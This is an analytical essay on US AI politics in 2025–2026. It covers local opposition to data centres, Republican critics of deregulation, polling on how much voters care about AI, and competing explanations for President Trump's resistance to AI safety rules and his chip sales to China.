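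Niquette and Cook describe the dispute in Lordstown, Ohio, where a developer proposed a $3.6 billion data centre. The developer offered $10.8 million for the water system and predicted 1,600 jobs at the peak of construction, but only 120 permanent ones. The village council tried to block large data centres, and the mayor said the issue had decided four council elections. One retiree told the council he could not afford a higher electric or water bill.

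A year later, on 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to CNBC. They sided with data-centre opponents on nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, the news site Capital B reported.

These results show how strongly people felt in those places, but they don't represent the whole country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a developer has proposed a project and neighbours have already organised against it. National polls are less lopsided. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, 21% favoured them and the rest were neutral. Republicans opposed them by a narrower margin, 38% to 28%.

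People can oppose a data centre without supporting AI safety rules. A family worried about its power bill might welcome a data centre that brought its own generator, whatever models it trained, and a law requiring safety tests would not lower the family's bill. Republicans distinguished between the two issues in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 61% of them wanted stricter AI regulation but only 43% supported limits on building data centres. Among Democrats, the figures were 80% and 69%.

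The two causes overlap. Some people oppose a data centre because they dislike what AI is doing to jobs or schools, and the local planning board is the only official body that will hear them. USC found that 78% of adults said the government did too little to regulate data centres, and 76% said the same about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would rather ban local data centres than allow them with no AI rules, but 38% preferred a ban when the alternative included safety requirements, job protections and other safeguards. The results of a ballot measure can't show which motive each voter had.

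Mancur Olson's account of collective action helps explain why opponents of data centres have won more than supporters of safety rules. A data centre burdens a few thousand neighbours who can attend the same council meeting, while the dangers of a frontier model are spread across everyone. Neighbours can also win through local government, whereas safety campaigners need a legislature to act.

Data Center Watch, a monitor run by an AI intelligence company, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects in the second quarter of 2025. If enough places refuse data centers, AI developers will have less computing power or will pay more for it. That might slow AI development, but it would not require developers to test their models.

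### Republican opponents of deregulation

Some of the strongest objections to Trump's AI policy have come from his own party. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, has attacked AI on economic, political and religious grounds. In November 2025 he warned his podcast listeners that technology companies wanted their productivity only until robots could replace them.

The same month, as officials drafted the order against state AI laws, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia defended the states' right to set their own AI policies. Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development* describes technology regulation as a point of division between industry donors and populists in Trump's coalition. Within days, Greene announced her resignation from Congress after a wider break with Trump.

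DeSantis then proposed an "AI bill of rights" for Florida, but it failed. In January 2026 he criticised attempts to "let Big Tech write the rules", according to CTech, an Israeli business news site. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah promoted AI legislation despite White House opposition and said regulation should be left to the states. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, called for stronger protections for her state's citizens.

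Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants federal rules, and in September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to an Energy Department evaluation programme before releasing them. The bill goes well beyond the voluntary reviews Trump has accepted, and beyond anything DeSantis or Cox has asked the federal government to do.

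These Republicans agree that the industry should not be left alone, but they don't share a policy. The governors mostly want room to legislate, Bannon focuses mainly on workers, and Hawley would give a federal department new powers. Each has a reason to oppose a ban on state laws, so their alliance is well suited to stopping one. Passing a federal statute would be harder for them, because it would have to settle how much authority the states kept.

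There is also concern at institutions close to the White House. In November 2025, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank where several of Trump's cabinet secretaries used to work, announced a $10 million project on AI policies for workers. Its chair, the former congressman Chris Stewart, said Republicans would ignore the economic implications "at our peril". The project's staff, however, said they supported Trump's policies.

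The administration disputes the populists' premise. A White House official told Niquette and Cook that AI would help American workers, not replace them, and that leading in AI would create jobs and lower prices. Other Republicans see a local benefit. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio called rising electricity prices a legitimate topic, but he had intervened to keep his state's sales-tax exemption for data centres.

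### Did voters care more in 2026?

An issue's salience is how much weight people give it when they judge politicians, which is different from what they think of the issue. Navigator measures something close to salience by asking people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that year.

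Most of that rise came in about two months, when the heads of leading developers called for a slowdown and Trump refused. By October, AI ranked equal to crime and taxes but still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

Voters seem much more concerned about AI regulation when polls don't make them choose between issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% wanted presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs. It is easy to call an issue urgent when no other issue is on the list, so Navigator's 21% is a better guide to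 how many people might vote based on AI. Even that figure is probably too high, since an issue in fifth place rarely decides anyone's vote.

Both parties had reason to mention AI in the 2026 campaign. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In the same poll, 42% thought Democrats would handle AI better, while 29% thought Republicans would. Democrats' lead on AI had been smaller in an April survey by Fox News (2026), at 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error.

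But AI may not have won the Democrats many votes. Their 13-point lead on the issue in the Quinnipiac poll was close to their 12-point lead for control of the House, and smaller than their 24-point lead on health care. Many of the people who preferred the Democrats on AI were probably naming the party they already supported. AP-NORC found that about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

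Data centres were easier to campaign on because voters could see them and dislike their effects without knowing anything about AI models. Annie Andrews, for example, nicknamed her opponent in South Carolina "Data Center Darline". The AI super PACs often advertised on other subjects, which suggests that their strategists doubted AI would change many votes.

### Why majorities have not produced a federal law

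The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers one explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules affect jobs and whole industries, but voters seldom think about them. Politicians therefore gained little by taking an interest, so they deferred to managers, who knew the subject, had the staff to lobby on it, and usually got the rules they wanted.

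Culpepper argued that business power depends heavily on whether an issue gets little public attention. On such issues, he thought expertise and lobbying mattered more than campaign donations, and he expected business to do best where the rules were informal, such as codes that companies drew up themselves. Managers had a harder time over executive pay, which angered voters and gave politicians a reason to defy managers.

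Frontier AI looked like a quiet issue for most of 2025. It was technical, few voters put it among their priorities, and developers governed themselves mainly through their own safety policies. The theory fits the lack of a federal law in that period fairly well. It fits the defeat of the moratorium on state laws less well, because most of the industry's allies lost that fight even though the issue drew little public attention. Governors, child-safety groups and musicians were following it, and organised opponents like these can make up for a lack of interest among voters.

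By the autumn of 2026, AI had become a prominent political issue, and the government responded with the September accord. But the accord was voluntary and let companies choose their own auditors. It gave officials a very easy way to show concern without passing a law. Voters who hear that the companies have promised independent audits may feel that the problem has been dealt with.

Timing is a simpler explanation. AI's importance to voters rose mostly between August and October, just before an election, when Congress passes few major laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned of AI's dangers, said in October that AI was not most Americans' main concern and shouldn't be. Yam News reported that Congress was expected to make no progress until after the election. If AI's growing importance to voters leads to legislation, the effect should appear in the Congress that meets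 in January 2027.

The majority who support regulation also disagree about what it should involve. Some want federal rules and others state rules, and their views range from stopping development to setting only principles. A bill has to choose among these positions and loses some supporters with each choice, while its opponents need to block it at only one stage.

Republican voters have put little pressure on Trump to change his AI policy. Most want more regulation, but more approve of his policy than disapprove, and the largest group has no opinion of it. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That would require the votes of many Republicans, who so far have little reason to expect their supporters to punish them for siding with him.

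## Do financial interests explain the US president's stance?

President Trump's investments probably did not cause his opposition to AI regulation, because he took much the same position before he owned most of them, though they may have strengthened it since. A president with no shares could also oppose regulation because the economy relies on AI investment and a few trusted advisers come from the technology industry.

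### The case that they do

Three days after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown, Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's former labour secretary, argued that money explained Trump's reaction. *Follow the money* (Reich, 2026) contrasts Trump's dismissal of the safety warnings with the profits his sons' venture firms are making from data centres. In a post a week later, Reich (2026) added that Trump himself was "heavily invested in the corporations pushing AI".

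Truthdig's *Why Does Trump Love AI?* (2026), a reprint of the essay, points readers first to the sons' investment in American Data Centers. That is a poor example, since the company had turned to bitcoin mining more than a year earlier. The data-centre fund at 1789 Capital, Donald Trump Jr.'s firm, is a better one. Other facts make Reich's case stronger:

- Trump knows what he owns, and the criminal conflict-of-interest statute doesn't cover him.
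- A slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres, which are what his accounts and his son's firm have bought.
- Most voters wanted stricter rules, and so did several heads of AI companies, so he wasn't simply following either group.
- He let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China while arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China.

Richard Painter, the former Bush ethics lawyer, warned that Trump or his appointees might "pursue policies that increase the value of those stocks". Mollman, in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, reports both this warning and the White House's usual reply that outside managers choose the investments. Ethics lawyers consulted by the Washington Post saw no evidence that anyone had broken conflict-of-interest laws, according to a summary by Davis (2026).

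### Four other explanations

Trump's supporters and critics have offered at least four other explanations for his stance. All of them predict that he would resist general rules for AI, so his resistance can't show which is right, but their other predictions differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| The family's investments | He favours companies his family owns over similar ones, and his position shifts when the investments do |
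| Competition with China | He keeps the best chips from China, and would consider a slowdown that also bound China |
| An economy that depends on AI investment | A president with no AI shares would do much the same, and the stance would weaken if AI stopped driving growth |
| Donors and allies in technology | Policy follows whoever has his ear, and changes when he falls out with them |
| A general preference for deregulation | He removes rules in every industry, and avoids government control of AI companies in any form |

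### Did the stance come before the shares?

In February 2019 Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that told agencies to prioritize AI research and reduce barriers to using AI. The White House budget office followed in November 2020 with guidance telling agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper AI innovation. Trump had little to gain from this as an investor, since most of his wealth was in property and a spokesman had said in 2016 that Trump had sold all his shares.

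Trump signed his January 2025 order on AI in his first week back in office. At the end of 2024, his shares in Nvidia and the eleven data-centre companies that CREW later counted made up at most about 0.02% of his wealth. His accounts bought most of their AI shares after he revoked Biden's order.

The most recent purchases don't explain Trump's refusal of a slowdown either. Mollman found that his accounts bought up to $380,000 of Nvidia shares in September 2026, which added no more than 3% to the at least $13 million they already held.

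The 2019 order is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because nobody was then proposing safety tests for frontier models that Trump could reject. Keeping his old position after the heads of leading developers had warned of disaster was a new decision, and by then he owned the shares. Trump Jr. had also joined 1789 Capital two months before the 2025 inauguration.

Trump was not always so enthusiastic about AI. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) recalls a 2024 interview in which he worried that a deepfake could start a nuclear war. "We have to be very careful with it," he said, but he added that AI was going to happen and that the country had to take the lead over China. He barely mentioned AI in the rest of his campaign.

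On his second day in office, Trump stood beside Sam Altman to announce a $500 billion investment in data centres. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest grew once he saw how much AI companies could promise to invest, which was far more than the $5 billion or $10 billion a big car company might promise. If that is right, other people's investments drew his interest, rather than his own.

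### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Chip exports are a better test because Nvidia's interest conflicts with the usual way of competing with China. The Biden administration began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits.

Trump first tightened the limits. In April 2025 his administration stopped H20 sales to China by requiring a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House in July. Days later the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences, which Becher describes as a quiet reversal in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August the companies agreed to give the government a share of their revenue.

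In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, but not Nvidia's newest chips. A January 2026 rule then ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for these sales. They would instead consider each application, subject to security requirements and a limit tied to the chip's US sales.

The public learned how officials had used the rule only in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. ABC News reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the companies had asked to sell. Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

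The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Tencent and Alibaba have disputed the allegation. Approval doesn't mean a sale took place. Nvidia said it had made only limited, authorised shipments, and the Commerce Department said its rule had added significant security requirements for applicants.

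By the time the records came out, policy had changed again. The administration had blocked Chinese companies from using the latest chips remotely by renting computing power in other countries, and Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict one such overseas company, which was under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China.

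#### The argument for selling

The administration argues that selling chips is a way of competing with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs with Nvidia's software, which makes it costly for them to switch.
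2. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.
3. Huawei can then use the income and experience to make better chips and sell them to the rest of the world.
4. Allowing some sales keeps that money flowing to Nvidia, which can spend it on staying ahead.

Huang has made a related argument in Washington. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he says restrictions haven't slowed Chinese AI.

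Critics doubt the second step most. China's government wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and it has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers might therefore use American chips to train better models now and still switch to Huawei when its chips are good enough. Huawei also couldn't yet make enough advanced chips to replace those Nvidia would have sold, so each Nvidia chip sold may add to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip.

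The July reversal also had a bargaining motive. Lutnick linked it to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth minerals. A president could ease chip controls for that reason without having any view on Nvidia's software.

#### How the explanations fare

The easing suits Nvidia's shareholders, including Trump, but a $100 billion rise in Nvidia's value would have brought him at most about $1.1 million. A gain of that size is a weak reason for someone worth billions to take a political risk with China policy.

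Two of his decisions also conflicted with his interests as a shareholder. The April 2025 halt cost Nvidia billions, but it is weaker evidence against a financial motive because he owned much less of the company then. The November 2026 limits came when his holding was probably near its largest.

Huang's influence explains the sequence better. Policy changed in Nvidia's favour soon after he met Trump, and Axios reports that Huang said Trump answered his texts at any hour. The limits returned in the week after Huang resigned, as would be expected if allies were shaping Trump's policy, although the investigation before his resignation had also given officials a security reason to act.

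Competition with China can still explain the exports, but only if one accepts the dependence argument. It also doesn't easily explain why Trump has said that the US "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI, as ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports. If his only objection to a slowdown were that China would overtake the United States, an agreement binding both countries might answer it. He may think that China would cheat, and it would be hard to check whether a country is secretly training a large model.

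### Controls on Anthropic

Trump has a long record of removing rules. In his first term he set a target of repealing two regulations for each new one, and in January 2025 he ordered agencies to identify ten to repeal for each new one. He has also loosened rules on oil drilling, vehicle emissions and banking, so his AI policy would not be surprising even if his family owned nothing in the industry.

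Trump's treatment of Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported to officials, and Anthropic then shut off access to both models. Masnick (2026) observes that some pro-Trump venture capitalists who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did it.

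Someone who opposed government control of AI on principle would have objected. Trump seems to object to rules that apply to every company in advance, but much less to government action against individual companies. Case-by-case control leaves more power with the president, which may be part of its appeal.

An explanation based on the president's allies fits the episode a little better, since Anthropic had quarrelled publicly with David Sacks and funded a campaign for stronger regulation. But officials had a security reason, and they also delayed a model from OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to a Trump super PAC.

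### Who asked for a slowdown, and who didn't

In September 2026 Trump refused the AI slowdown that four heads of companies that build frontier models wanted, which suggests that those companies had not captured his policy. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also indicated agreement with the slowdown. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy.

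The people Trump agreed with mostly sell to AI developers or invest in technology. Two days after Amodei's call, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that robots were not going to take over the world. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Huang and Sacks as Trump's advisers on the subject. At the White House lunch two weeks later, Huang sat on Trump's right, according to the seating chart described in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

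This division follows the companies' interests fairly well. A developer that slows down together with its rivals keeps its place in the market and saves money on training, but chipmakers then sell fewer chips and data-centre builders may be left with empty buildings. The refusal therefore looks more like capture by investors, chipmakers and builders than by AI labs. Meta is a partial exception, because it develops models and yet Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger. However, it is also one of the largest builders of data centres.

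Donations explain the split less well. Elon Musk, the largest donor, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, but Trump refused the slowdown that Musk supported. Huang seems to have had more influence because he had access to Trump and agreed with what Trump already thought.

The labs' wishes may still have mattered. In 2025 the administration's attempts to override state AI laws matched what OpenAI had asked for. The labs' public statements may also differ from what their lobbyists say in private. And Trump may have already decided against a slowdown and listened to Huang for that reason.

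Some commentators on both the left and the right distrust what the labs want. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture and added that developers faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

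### Why governments protect growth

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why a government may favour business without receiving donations or owning shares. His argument has four steps:

1. In a market economy, private companies decide most of what the country invests, where it builds and whom it employs.
2. A government can forbid companies to do things, but it can't easily order them to invest. It has to persuade them with favourable conditions.
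3. If companies invest less, people lose jobs and income, and voters blame the government.
4. Officials who want to stay in office therefore give business much of what it needs, often before anyone asks.

Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, he stressed that companies don't have to conspire or threaten anyone, because a policy that makes investment less profitable automatically reduces investment. On this account, a leader with no shares in AI companies would act much as Trump has, as long as growth depended on AI.

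#### How much of the economy depends on AI

By one measure, US economic growth in early 2025 depended almost entirely on AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 4% of US output but 92% of its growth in the first half of the year. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

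That figure exaggerates AI's role for three reasons. The category includes ordinary office computers and software. Much of the equipment is also imported, and imports don't add to a country's output. A $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to both investment and imports, so the two cancel out. Finally, Furman pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow. He guessed, very roughly, that this might have made up for about half of the lost growth.

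More recent figures suggest the boom has continued. The Commerce Department raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. Shalev (2026), in *NEW*, reports that intellectual property products, especially software, led the upward revision to investment. Shalev treats this software spending as AI spending, but companies buy software for many other purposes.

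The stock market depends even more clearly on AI. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Nvidia alone made up about 8% of the index that autumn. A sharp fall in AI shares would shrink the retirement savings of millions of voters.

The AI boom may also protect a government from the consequences of its other policies. In *The A.I. Boom Is Masking Trump's Policy Blunders* (2025), Yale law professor Natasha Sarin argued that markets often discipline policymakers, but that AI was hiding the damage from Trump's mistaken economic policies. She wanted him to change those policies. If she is right, he has even more to lose from an AI slowdown, because voters would notice the damage.

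#### Does the theory fit?

Trump openly defends data centres on economic grounds. *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* (Childs, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which he promised lower taxes and "jobs all over the place" to communities that accepted them. Politicians without his investments make similar arguments. Smith reports that Kevin Stitt, Oklahoma's Republican governor, and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, appeared together to argue that data centres were an opportunity for their states. Biden, in his last week as president, ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres.

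But Biden also made developers share their safety tests with the government, and California and New York have passed safety laws though they too depend on technology and finance. The theory therefore better explains why leaders promote data centres than why they refuse safety rules. A testing requirement might cost a developer a few million dollars, which is unlikely to stop it from building a data centre that costs billions. However, Biden had less to lose because the AI boom was smaller when he acted.

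The political scientist David Vogel raised a more general objection to Lindblom. The US Congress passed strict laws on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products around 1970, when companies controlled investment just as they do now. Business influence rises and falls, so control over investment can't be the only thing that determines it.

Refusing to regulate could even reduce investment. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Trump's Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn't Even Good for AI* that the administration's permissiveness is bad for the companies too. Childs cites research by Data Center Watch finding that developers cancelled 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. A president who cared only about growth might accept some rules to reassure the public, especially if he expected an accident to cause a harsher reaction later. But voters may object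 more to data centres' effect on power bills than to a lack of AI safety tests. If so, safety rules would save few projects.

### The case for light regulation

Trump's policy should be judged on its merits, whatever he gains from it, because a financial interest in a policy doesn't make the policy wrong. There are serious arguments in its favour.

One reason to delay AI regulation that doesn't depend on financial interests is that safety testing is still immature. A statute written around today's tests could force companies to spend money on the wrong precautions for years. Congress can add a rule later but often finds it hard to repeal one. Waiting is also risky, because an accident could happen first and cause irreversible harm.

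A second argument is that existing law gives developers reason to be careful. They can be sued over harm their products cause, and prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes. Sacks told developers who were frightened of their own models to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The threat of lawsuits is weaker for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Amodei answered that voluntary restraint by one company would not be enough, because its rivals would carry on.

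Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) expresses this libertarian suspicion in its title. The objection is strongest against licences that only large developers can afford, and weaker against a duty to report accidents.

According to the argument about China, a slowdown in one country would only give the lead to another, perhaps one that takes fewer precautions. Anyone who believes that a small lead could decide which country dominates the century should be very reluctant to give it up, and should also be cautious about selling China nearly 900,000 advanced chips. The administration can consistently oppose a slowdown and support the chip sales only if the dependence argument is right.

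Delay would also postpone any benefits from AI, such as new medicines. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely a disaster is, and people who have studied the question disagree widely.

### How far each test narrows the field

The timing test makes it very unlikely that Trump took his original position because of his shares, but it doesn't rule out that the shares made him less willing to change it. The test is weaker for his sons' private interests, because several of those began around the time he returned to office.

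Trump's decision to allow chip exports to China is evidence against the view that he simply wants to hold China back, and the controls on Anthropic are evidence against the view that he opposes regulation on principle. But these decisions don't specifically suggest that his own shares were the motive. He gained little from the exports, and lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explains the policy changes at least as well.

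The president's refusal of the September requests for a slowdown is the most useful evidence for ruling out explanations. It makes capture by the AI labs a poor explanation, and it shows that a very large donation wasn't enough to get a slowdown. Dependence on AI investment, the influence of allies such as Huang and Sacks, and the family's investments all fit the refusal, because all three favour the people who sell chips and build data centres.

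Changed circumstances would help show whether the economy, his advisers or his family's money best explains Trump's stance. A long fall in AI investment would weaken the economic motive. If Trump still refused safety rules after that, his advisers or his family's money would become a more likely reason. If he sold his shares and his son's firm left the AI business, but his policy stayed the same, the investments would look unimportant.
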